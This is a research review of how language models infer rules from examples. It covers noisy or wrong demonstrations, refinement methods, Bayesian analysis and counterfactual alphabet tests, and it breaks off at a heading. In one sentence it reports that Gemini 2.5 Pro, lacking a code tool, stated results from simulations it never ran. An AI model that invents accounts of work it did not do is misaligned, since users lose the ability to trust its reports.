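Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong demonstration can leave a task without a definite answer, and that people might also struggle. They therefore asked online workers to write rules for 50 of the list function tasks, each with one of its eight demonstrations wrong. Three workers wrote a rule for each task. Three others compared each rule with the model's and judged which was clearer and which fitted the examples better, with the option of rating the two equally good or equally bad.

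In one version of the task, the instructions included a hint that some examples might be wrong. A rule's score is the share of comparisons in which the judges rated it better than its rival or equally good. The table shows how much that score changed, relative to clean demonstrations:

| | Model, no hint | People, no hint | Model, hint | People, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the examples | −57.6% | −38.9% | −31.3% | −33.6% |
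| Clarity | −18.1% | −7.6% | −16.9% | +1.4% |

Without the hint, fit fell much more for the model's rules than for people's, but with it the drops were about equal. The hint cut the model's loss almost in half but made only a small difference to people, perhaps because they were already allowing for mistakes. Much of the model's disadvantage in fit therefore seems to have come from assuming the demonstrations were correct.

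Even with the hint, the model's rules lost more clarity than people's did. But the judges barely agreed with each other about clarity. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.15 for clarity and 0.54 for fit, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each side's score also depends on how good the other side's rules are. If the model's rules get worse, people's rules win more comparisons without being any better, so people's own decline may be larger than it looks. If the judges saw the corrupted demonstrations, even a perfect rule would have seemed to fit only seven of the eight. The comparison is good evidence that noise hurts people too, but it doesn't show how many noisy tasks people would solve.

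### Ciphers, lists and sums in unusual bases

Li and colleagues used ten demonstrations per task and made up to three of them wrong by putting random incorrect letters or numbers in the outputs. They tested list functions and three ciphers that replace each letter of a word with another. The Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. The keyboard cipher matches the alphabet to the order of the keys on a keyboard, so A becomes Q and B becomes W.

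In the main test, the models had to write the rule as a program without first reasoning in words. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Wrong demonstrations | Caesar | Atbash | Keyboard | List functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.7 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| | 10% | 32.0 | 12.7 | 3.7 | 28.4 |
| | 20% | 29.0 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 23.5 |
| | 30% | 21.3 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.7 |
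| GPT-4o | 0% | 68.3 | 48.0 | 4.7 | 39.9 |
| | 10% | 75.3 | 34.7 | 3.7 | 36.9 |
| | 20% | 75.3 | 27.3 | 1.7 | 31.9 |
| | 30% | 64.7 | 22.7 | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 50.0 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 43.1 |
| | 10% | 24.3 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 40.8 |
| | 20% | 15.3 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 35.3 |
| | 30% | 11.0 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 30.5 |

The list functions gave the most regular results. All three models lost accuracy with each increase in the number of wrong demonstrations, and at three they had lost between 29% and 37% of their original accuracy. The loss was substantial but gradual, unlike GPT-4o's collapse on ARC.

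The cipher results are harder to interpret. On Atbash, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 22.7%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 6.3% to 16.0%. On the Caesar cipher, GPT-4o improved from 68.3% to 75.3% with one or two wrong demonstrations, but DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 50.0% to 15.3% with two.

The results may be erratic partly because the cipher tasks contain so few rules. Each of the 250 list function tasks has its own operation, but all 100 Atbash tasks use the same rule and differ only in their example words. The scores therefore depend on how readily a model recognises a particular cipher from different sets of words.

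GPT-4o's gain on the Caesar cipher could owe a good deal to luck. The three runs differed very little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on clean data, but that only measures how much the score changes when the model repeats the test. It doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of words. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error from that choice is roughly

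$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

so a gain of seven points isn't strong evidence that noise helped. GPT-4o's 25-point fall on Atbash is much harder to put down to luck.

Li and colleagues also tested addition in bases 7, 8 and 9, with one demonstration in ten following ordinary decimal addition. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved none of these tasks when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-V3 solved most of them when it could reason step by step first, but the single decimal sum lowered its accuracy from 96% to 83% in base 8 and from 81.5% to 67.5% in base 9. GPT-4o still did badly, even without noise, solving 22% in base 8 and 3% in each of bases 7 and 9.

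### How many outcomes would flip without noise?

The consistency score is central to the paper's argument that models are unstable. The 70% score mentioned earlier, with no change in accuracy, came from DeepSeek-R1 on Atbash. These are R1's full results with one wrong demonstration in ten:

| Tasks | Solved in both conditions | Solved in neither | Solved only without noise | Solved only with noise |
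|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash (100) | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| List functions (250) | 165 | 54 | 25 | 6 |

Li and colleagues don't report how many outcomes flip between two clean runs, so we can't assume that noise caused all the flips. They ran the tests in the previous table three times, so they could have calculated this number for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but they published only the averages and standard deviations. R1's results appear to come from one run in each condition.

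Answers probably varied somewhat between clean runs, even though the experimenters set the temperature to 0. DeepSeek-V3's clean accuracy on Atbash had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the three runs, and that figure doesn't reflect changes from right to wrong that were offset by changes from wrong to right.

Chance alone could produce more flips than R1 showed. If R1 had an independent 65% chance of solving each Atbash task on each run, about 46% of the outcomes would differ between two clean runs. The observed 30% is lower, so some tasks must have been consistently easier than others. The flips were also evenly split between the two directions, as they would tend to be if noise had no effect.

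The noisy prompts also had only nine correct demonstrations, because the wrong one replaced a correct one to keep the total at ten. R1's success depends on the words used, since it solved 65 of the clean Atbash tasks and failed 35 with the same rule. A better control would replace one correct demonstration with another correct one and count how many tasks change between solved and failed.

The list function results are much stronger evidence. R1's accuracy on these tasks fell from 76.0% to 68.4%, with 25 tasks going from solved to unsolved and six going the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tries. As a rough estimate, chance would account for about six flips in each direction, and the changed demonstrations would account for the other 19 losses.

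### Rules that fail a simple check

Some of the failures in the study were unrelated to noise. Li and colleagues print three wrong responses, and all the demonstrations quoted with them are correct.

In the first case, GPT-4o had to infer that the sums were in base 7 but guessed base 8. It tested the guess on three sums and got 116, 106 and 47, where the demonstrations had 126, 116 and 50. It still concluded that base 8 explained the outputs. In the second case, the sums were in base 9, and GPT-4o decided that the rule was to add 10 to the ordinary decimal sum, which fits only four of the ten demonstrations.

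In the third response, which is about Atbash, the model measured how far each letter had moved along the alphabet and found that the distances varied, as they must when the alphabet is reversed. It suggested that some examples might be incorrect and proposed that every letter moves 21 places, a distance that came up often. This rule gets none of the ten words right.

The model had some reason to suspect the examples, because every prompt in the study includes a warning that some may be wrong, even when none are. Such a warning can help a model discard a wrong example, but here the model used it to dismiss valid evidence against an incorrect rule. Because the warning was always present, we can't tell from the study how often that happened or whether the warning did more good than harm.

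*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models fail to learn altered arithmetic because they dismiss the unfamiliar sums as noise and fall back on the usual rules. It found that models did treat a consistent altered rule as meaningful, but failed because they couldn't infer it. The Atbash response is therefore probably not typical of how models fail.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. With one wrong demonstration in ten, GPT-4o solved 34.7% of the Atbash tasks when it answered directly and 20.0% when it reasoned first, although reasoning raised its score on the Caesar cipher from 75.3% to 85.0%. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that written-out reasoning can lower accuracy on rule induction more generally. They describe three ways it goes wrong: the model divides the problem badly, makes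 a mistake in one of the steps, or summarises the steps incorrectly at the end. GPT-4o's base-7 answer is a clear case of the third, since its own calculations had already refuted the rule.

### Sample-steered Rule Refinement

Running these rules on the demonstrations would have exposed all three mistakes. Li and colleagues built a method around this kind of check, called Sample-steered Rule Refinement (SRR). With ten demonstrations, it works as follows:

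1. Split the demonstrations into two groups. Ask the model for one rule based on each group and a third based on all ten.
2. Run the three rules as Python programs on all ten demonstrations, and keep the one that gets the most right.
3. If its score reaches a preset threshold, stop. Otherwise, show the model some of the demonstrations that the rule gets right and some that it gets wrong, and ask for a revision.
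4. Run the revised rule on all ten demonstrations, and keep it only if it scores higher than the old one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to three times.

If only one demonstration is wrong, the split ensures that the model proposes at least one rule from clean data, because the error can be in only one group. With groups of five, the chance that one group is clean falls to 4 in 9 with two wrong demonstrations and 1 in 6 with three. Li and colleagues compared SRR with other methods only at 10% noise, where a clean group is guaranteed.

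One of the alternatives was majority voting, in which the model produces several chains of reasoning and the most common result wins. Another was self-correction, in which the model criticises and revises its own rule without running it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one wrong demonstration in ten:

| Method | GPT-4o, lists | GPT-4o, Atbash | DeepSeek-V3, lists | DeepSeek-V3, Atbash |
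|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 40.4 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| Majority voting | 42.4 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| Self-correction | 39.6 | 23.0 | 47.2 | 19.0 |
| SRR, first two steps only | 54.0 | 51.0 | 62.8 | 48.0 |
| SRR, complete | 57.2 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 52.0 |

Voting helps when a model makes scattered mistakes, but not when it repeats the same one, such as mistaking Atbash for a Caesar cipher. Self-correction often did worse than a single chain of reasoning, possibly because the model can misread its own calculations. SRR was best or tied for best in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 on the keyboard cipher, where answering directly did better.

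Most of SRR's advantage comes from the first two steps. On list functions, the later revisions added only two or three points. It is less clear whether the advantage comes from the split or from running the programs, because none of the rival methods ran its rules. Li and colleagues did not include the natural comparison, the loop from Qiu and colleagues, which runs its rules but shows the model all the demonstrations every time.

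SRR also lost little accuracy to noise. The paper gives an average drop of 2.1%, but this figure counts gains as losses. Across the 14 combinations, the net fall works out to about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for majority voting. The voting result for DeepSeek-V3 in base 9 is uncertain, because one table gives 81% and another gives 94%, which would equal SRR's score.

If one of ten demonstrations is wrong, a true rule gets only nine right. This is why noise is a problem for the earlier loop, and why the threshold matters in SRR. SRR would stop at that rule with a threshold of 90%, but with a threshold of 100% it would keep prompting for revisions, and the revision prompt includes the flat statement that the current rule is not correct.

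### Many demonstrations instead of ten

Wrong examples do less harm when the model sees dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 300 functions taken from programming exercises, with 64, 256 or 1,024 demonstrations each. In between 1/64 and 3/4 of the demonstrations, they replaced the correct output with another example's output. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight were wrong, and it remained reasonable even when three quarters were.

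These results contradict each other less than they seem to. If three quarters of 64 demonstrations are wrong, 16 correct ones are left, which is more than either of the other two studies provided. The wrong ones have nothing in common, so the only shared rule is the one the correct ones follow. The models also didn't need all 64. Without noise, GPT-4o scored about 52% with 16 demonstrations and 57% with 64, so a model that could ignore the errors would lose little accuracy.

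The scoring was also more lenient. Yan and colleagues asked directly for the output of each test case and counted the share of correct answers, so a model got credit for a partly correct rule. By the same kind of measure, GPT-4's single rules in the 2023 study also fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, when one demonstration in eight was wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested warnings most directly, by comparing three prompts. The first did not mention errors, the second warned that a small portion of the examples were incorrect, and the third gave the exact number. For most models, the choice of prompt made no significant difference. However, the hint in the 2023 study helped GPT-4 considerably, and a note about noise helped GPT-4o a little on ARC. A warning may matter more when there are few examples, because errors are then harder to spot by comparison with the rest, but no one has varied the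 warning and the number of examples together in small sets.

### A single example of a rival rule

Random errors don't suggest any particular alternative, but a wrong demonstration can also be a perfect example of a different rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied this case with four small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The model might see

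```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
```

and have to work out 6 ? 3. Three demonstrations point to addition and one to subtraction, so the expected answer is 9. In the other task, the models learned invented words for colours and objects, again with one false translation.

One wrong demonstration among four to eight lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct. The same error also lowered accuracy more in some positions than in others, although the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the rule.

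The design avoids some of the problems with the R1 comparison. Each noisy prompt has a clean version that differs only in the corrupted demonstration, and the models ran at temperature 0. Jiao and colleagues also checked the new wrong answers and found that 81% of Qwen3-4B's and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's followed the false operator. With three operators, a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would match the false demonstration half the time. Both figures are well above that, so the models were often following the false demonstration.

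Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect which operators the demonstrations contained. With one wrong demonstration, the probes detected traces of both the true and the false operator in the models' middle layers. A model could therefore contain evidence for the right rule and still produce the wrong answer.

The experimenters then switched off a few attention heads that reacted strongly to the false demonstration. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off these heads improved accuracy on the noisy prompts by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads lowered it. But for Qwen3-4B the improvement was never more than 2%, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

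The prompt in this experiment contained no warning that an example might be wrong. The models were also small, so the results may not apply to the much stronger systems of late 2026. No one appears to have repeated any of these experiments on those systems.

### Checking the evidence and weighing it

A person who doubts an example can often test it by trying a similar input, but none of the experiments above let models do this. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests, including the one by Li and colleagues, for fixing the evidence in advance. It lets models choose their own inputs before they decide on a rule.

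Another approach is to train models to weigh uncertain evidence. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent thousands of short scenarios, many about sport, and translate each into a probabilistic program. Each program describes how chance and hidden facts, such as a player's strength, produce the observed results. Running it gives a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers trained two small models to reproduce those probabilities.

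Some of the scenarios resemble a set of demonstrations with one error. In one pattern, a player wins consistently but loses a single match, which should lower one's estimate of the player only a little. On sports scenarios with patterns absent from the training data, training improved the match between a Llama 3 model's estimates and people's judgments from an $R^2$ of 0.509 to 0.775, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training only on sports scenarios also reduced errors on medical ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test the trained models on rule induction with false demonstrations, which requires finding an exact rule as well as judging how far to trust each example.

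## How much should noise hurt a solver that does use rules?

A solver that relies entirely on rules and applies them perfectly can still fail when some demonstrations are wrong. How much accuracy it should lose depends on how much evidence the errors destroy and whether the solver allows for errors. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence, can be used to estimate the loss. The calculations below are illustrations based on simplified assumptions, not results from the noise studies.

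### One wrong demonstration in eight

Suppose the rule is "reverse the list" and one of eight demonstrations is wrong because it turns 3, 1, 4 into 4, 9, 3 instead of 4, 1, 3. The true rule fits seven demonstrations, while the rule "reverse the list, but turn 3, 1, 4 into 4, 9, 3" fits all eight.

Let $e$ be the probability that a demonstration is wrong, and assume that a wrong demonstration is equally likely to show any of $M$ wrong outputs. The eight outputs then have probability $(1-e)^7 \times e/M$ under the true rule and $(1-e)^8$ under the rival, so the evidence favours the rival by

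$$\frac{(1-e)^8}{(1-e)^7 \times e/M} = \frac{M(1-e)}{e}$$

With $M = 100$, the result depends heavily on the error rate that the solver assumes:

| Assumed error rate | Evidence in favour of the rival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 700 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 to 1 |
| 0 | infinite |

At an error rate of one in eight, the true rule wins only if it was more than 700 times as plausible as the rival before the solver saw any demonstrations. The rival's arbitrariness makes this threshold easier to meet. Its exception could have been any of 100 wrong outputs, and if none is more natural than the others, each version deserves at most a hundredth of the plausibility. This cancels $M$ and leaves a factor of 7. The rival also has to pick out one list from all possible lists, which should lower its plausibility by much more than a factor of 7.

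A short rival rule is harder to rule out. If adding a simple condition such as "unless the list contains a 9" happens to produce the wrong output, the resulting rule may not be 700 times less plausible than the true one. A solver that allows for errors may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real exception as noise, for example if the true rule is "reverse the list, but sort it if it starts with 0" and only one demonstration starts with 0. Tolerance for errors can therefore lower accuracy on clean puzzles.

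A solver that assumes clean demonstrations ($e = 0$) rejects the true rule, however plausible it was, if a demonstration contains even one error. One error per puzzle could therefore reduce the solver's accuracy to zero, even though it uses only rules.

### How models of human learning treat errors

Some well-known models of human learning make this strict assumption. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers from a hidden concept and asked which others belonged. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and almost nothing else. Tenenbaum explains this with a size principle. If the examples are random draws from a concept with $|h|$ members, then $n$ examples have probability $1/|h|^n$, so the evidence quickly favours the smallest concept that fits.

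In the same model, a concept that excludes even one example has probability zero. Replacing 64 with 63 would therefore rule out "powers of two", and the solver might settle on "numbers from 2 to 63". But if 5% of examples are random numbers from 1 to 100, the four numbers are more than 30 times as probable under "powers of two" as under that range, even though 63 is not a power of two.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built this kind of allowance into a model of how people learn categories. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by the assumed probability that an example is an outlier. In their worked example, a rule about one feature classifies seven of nine objects correctly, and a rule that combines four features classifies all nine. The model favours short rules, so the simple one starts out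 tens of thousands of times more plausible. With an outlier probability of 37%, simple rules remain much more probable. The two rules become equally probable at roughly 0.5%, and at 0.25% the complicated rule is about twice as probable as the simple one.

Later models of human learning have used similar allowances. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses the Goodman model with outlier probabilities of about 12% and 1%. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn the 250 list functions also used in the noise experiments. It starts with an error rate of 1%, then adjusts that rate to fit people's answers.

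Real solvers can also consider only a few rules at a time, so the order of the examples matters. Piriyakulkij and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with number concepts. People who saw 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39 settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. When the same numbers were shown with the 31 second, people settled on numbers around 30 and stayed with that idea. Bayes' rule on its own gives the same answer for either order.

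Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this effect with a program that uses GPT-4 to propose rules and Bayes' rule to weigh them. It keeps a limited set of candidate rules and revises them as each number arrives. Reducing the set from 70 candidates to 20 made the program behave like people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time, who held more strongly to their early ideas. Jiao and colleagues found that small language models were also sensitive to the position of a wrong demonstration, and the program's results show that a solver with explicit rules can have the same weakness.

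### Noisy copies of an output grid

In the ARC experiment, nearly every demonstration contained errors, so a solver that counted exact matches would have found almost none. But with noise in 5% of cells, the other 95% of each grid was intact, and a solver can use those cells.

Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, demonstrated this with software that searches for a short program to explain a set of examples. Every program it considers is a rule. Its success under noise depends on how it penalises mistakes. With an infinite penalty for any mismatch, it behaves like the solver that assumes clean demonstrations. When the penalty was instead the number of single-character edits between a program's output and the one shown, the software could typically recover the correct text-editing program from a handful of examples, even if every output was partly corrupted.

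The penalty has to suit the type of noise, so without any information about the noise, it has to be a guess. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) derives the best penalty from information about the noise source, and gives conditions under which the search converges on the correct program as examples accumulate.

Several noisy copies of the same grid make the problem much easier. Suppose each copy has an independent 5% chance of error in every cell, and the solver takes the majority value. With three copies, the vote can fail only if at least two are wrong:

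$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

With nine copies, at least five must be wrong:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{9-k} \approx 0.003\%$$

These are upper limits, because the correct value can still be the most common when the wrong copies disagree with each other. A 342-cell grid, as in one ARC puzzle, would have about 17 errors in a single copy and at most two or three after a vote among three copies. With nine copies, the vote would restore the whole grid about 99% of the time.

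Voting helps even at a noise level of 22.5% of cells, near the top of the range that Khandalkar and colleagues plotted. At that level, voting across nine copies leaves at most 3.2% of cells wrong, fewer than a single copy has at 5% noise. A large drop in accuracy is therefore harder to reconcile with rule use when the solver has nine copies than when it has one, particularly if the prompt identifies which demonstrations are copies. However, the solver has to match each cell across nine long strings of digits, which may be difficult for a language model for reasons unrelated to rules.

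### When a changed input makes a demonstration false

Noise in an input can be harmless or fatal, depending on the rule. Take this invented demonstration, in which noise changes the top-left cell from 4 to 7:

```
Clean input    Noisy input    Output

4 7 4          7 7 4          4 4 4
7 4 7          7 4 7          4 4 4
4 7 4          4 7 4          4 4 4
```

The clean demonstration fits two possible rules. The first is to paint the whole grid with the most common colour, and the second is to paint it with the colour of the centre cell. The noisy version no longer fits the first rule, because its input has five 7s and four 4s, but it still fits the second. A solver that treats the noisy demonstration as correct will therefore prefer the second rule even when the first is the right one.

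Changing one random cell makes this demonstration false 56% of the time under the most-common-colour rule and 11% of the time under the centre-cell rule. With three such demonstrations, the chance that at least one is false is 91% under the first rule and 30% under the second.

The size of the majority also matters. With six 4s and three 7s, one change would do no harm, but two could make the demonstration false. In a 10-by-10 grid with 60 cells of one colour and 40 of another, changing five cells can't reverse the majority.

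Reporting noise only as a share of cells doesn't show how much evidence the noise destroyed. Experimenters could measure this directly by running the true rule on each noisy input and counting how often the rule still produces the output shown.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Even if the evidence is sufficient, a solver has to weigh it properly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in the probabilities models assign to pieces of text with the changes Bayes' rule requires. It tested models that had only been pretrained on text, and found a closer match in larger and more capable ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extended the measure to the beliefs models state in words and those encoded in their internal activity. In games with hidden information, both kinds of belief followed Bayes'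 rule less closely as a game went on.

Models come much closer to an ideal solver when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the results of experiments on invented proteins and asked for the probability of each of eight protein classes. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon departed from the correct ones, and by the end they gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal solver did. With reasoning, the models computed the probabilities almost exactly in the simple version of the task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal solver throughout.

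A harder version had no exact formula, so solving it required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without a way to run code it reported results from simulations it had never run. With a Python tool, it matched the ideal solver.

These prompts supplied the possible classes, their initial probabilities and the probability of each experimental result. A solver facing a noisy puzzle has to work out for itself the candidate rules, how plausible each one is and the error rate. Models seem to be worse at supplying such assumptions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which described everyday situations without giving the probabilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were further from the calculated answers than those of the much smaller Llama 3 8B, even before Llama received extra training. These studies suggest that current reasoning models can do the arithmetic, but they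 don't establish that a model will allow, unprompted, for a demonstration being wrong.

### Which experiments left the answer recoverable?

The cipher tasks provided enough information to identify the rule even when three of the ten demonstrations were wrong. A Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts, and a random five-letter output would fit one of them by chance about twice in a million tries, so seven correct words that agree on a shift are overwhelming evidence for it. The Atbash and keyboard ciphers allow more alternatives if the solver treats them as arbitrary letter swaps, but seven words are more than enough to recognise Atbash's reversed alphabet.

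The base-8 sums also had a definite answer, although the wrong demonstration followed the familiar decimal rule. Base 8 fits nine of the ten sums and decimal addition fits one. With an error rate of one in ten and 100 possible wrong answers, each sum multiplies the odds in favour of the rule it fits by 900. Base 8 fits eight more sums than decimal addition, so the evidence favours it by about $4 \times 10^{23}$ to 1, enough to overcome almost any initial preference for decimal addition.

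In Jiao and colleagues' hidden-operator task, a wrong demonstration could follow only two other operators, so each demonstration is weaker evidence. At an error rate of one in eight, seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one still favour the true operator by about 7.5 million to 1. The prompt didn't warn of errors, but a solver has reason to suspect one because no single operator fits all eight demonstrations.

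The expected effect of noise is less certain for list functions. One error in eight demonstrations usually leaves enough evidence to identify the rule, unless it affects the only demonstration of some part of the rule. With four errors, the four correct demonstrations may be too few to identify a complicated rule. The true rule only has to fit clearly more demonstrations than any similarly simple rival, even if it fits less than a majority, as the much longer prompts that Yan and colleagues used illustrate.

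For the ARC puzzles, nine copies at 5% noise almost always preserve the answer. A single noisy output probably also preserves it when the rule fills large regions with colour, but a single noisy input may not preserve it if the rule depends on a few cells or a narrow majority.

The prompt also matters, because a solver that isn't warned about noise can reasonably assume a very low error rate. Li and colleagues' cipher tests are among the fairest because every prompt included a warning and the demonstrations still determined the answer. An ideal solver would have lost almost nothing on these tests, so missing evidence can't explain the large losses of GPT-4o on Atbash and DeepSeek-V3 on the Caesar cipher.

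## What happens when the rule stays the same but the symbols change?

Unlike noise in the demonstrations, a consistent change of symbols does not change the right answer, so a solver that applies rules perfectly should lose no accuracy. A language model that does worse after such a change may lack a general rule, or it may have the rule but perform one of the steps less reliably with unfamiliar symbols.

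*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual task" and explained the logic of these tests. A model should do about as well under an unfamiliar convention, such as arithmetic in base 9, as under the usual one if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure only suits the usual convention. GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the unfamiliar versions, but the results suggested that their skill depended at least partly on the usual conventions.

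### One analogy in two alphabets

Researchers have argued most about letter-string analogies. In the ordinary alphabet, if a b c d becomes a b c e, the last letter has moved one place along, so i j k l should become i j k m. The problem below has the same rule but a reordered alphabet, which the prompt spells out:

```
First 13 letters:  x y l k w b f z t n j r q
Last 13 letters:   a h v g m u o p d i c s e

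x y l k -> x y l w
t n j r -> ?
```

In this alphabet w follows k and q follows r, so the answer is t n j q. A solver that finds the rule but applies it to the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s. The step can also be two places instead of one, so that x y l k becomes x y l b and the answer is t n j a.

The single demonstration also fits the rule "replace the last letter with w", which gives t n j w. Researchers mark that answer wrong because most people see the change as a step along the alphabet. The answer counted as correct is therefore the one people usually prefer, and some wrong answers follow a less natural rule that also fits the demonstration.

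### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. The problems used six operations: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the one before it, removing a repeated letter, correcting one wrong letter in a sequence, and sorting. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. For example, if the students solved 50% of the problems, GPT-3 would solve 64%.

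They also created the Digit Matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices with digits in place of figures. In a simple problem, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, so the missing digit is 6. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students on these too, although the best student solved every problem. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli later confirmed the digit-matrix effects with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

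Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the tasks. As further evidence, they noted that GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same letter-string problems, with a correlation of 0.7.

### New alphabets

In *Response* (2024, first published in 2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar letter-string problems. They gave GPT-3 the reordered alphabet shown above with steps of two, and its accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six operations. The 121 students who took the same test still did well.

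GPT-3's performance held up on the other two operations, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that neither requires the solver to produce a letter that isn't already in the string. So GPT-3 could still edit a string, but it couldn't work out which new letter the unfamiliar order required.

This test changed the alphabet and the step size together. The larger step lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most operations even in the ordinary alphabet. With the new alphabet alone, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every operation except moving the first letter back. The near-zero scores therefore overstate the effect of the new alphabet.

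In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also built alphabets from non-letter symbols. They tested 263 people recruited online and three GPT models. In the simplest problems, the second string differs from the first only in its letters. Harder ones have one to three further differences, which Lewis and Mitchell call generalisations, such as running the second string backwards or repeating each letter.

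The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

GPT-3's score with one generalisation leaves out the symbol alphabets, which the other scores in that column include, so it looks better than it should.

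On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. On problems with one generalisation, people also did much worse with symbols than with letters, and on problems with three, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet. The evidence that people are robust to these changes therefore comes mainly from the easy problems.

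Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of the wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the demonstration, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which a habit learned from ordinary text would explain. Very few people made this mistake.

### Digits replaced, and a blank moved

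Lewis and Mitchell changed the Digit Matrices in two ways. In one version, symbols replaced the digits. In the other, the blank could be anywhere in the matrix instead of always at the bottom right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Original digits | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

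Replacing the digits made almost no difference to people or models. This rules out the simplest explanation for the letter-string failures, that the models can only handle patterns in familiar symbols.

In the symbol matrices, a solver only needs to see which symbols are the same and which are different. Lewis and Mitchell left out the problems in which digits rise or fall across a row, because the symbols have no natural order. In most of the letter-string problems, however, the solver has to use an order that it has just read in the prompt. The models seem to have had trouble with the unfamiliar order, not the unfamiliar symbols.

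Leaving out rising and falling sequences also makes the comparison slightly uneven. These were among the harder problems in the original study, and the averages for digits appear to include them, which could hide a small drop in accuracy caused by the symbols. When Lewis and Mitchell compared matching types of problem, the models were slightly less accurate with symbols on one type, in which each row combines sets of digits, and people were somewhat less accurate on problems with three rules.

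Moving the blank lowered both models' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, although the rule and the digits stayed the same. A model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but it has to go back to fill one in the middle. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine checks, so it could parse the layout, while GPT-3.5 did so in six of nine.

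### Was it a failure to count?

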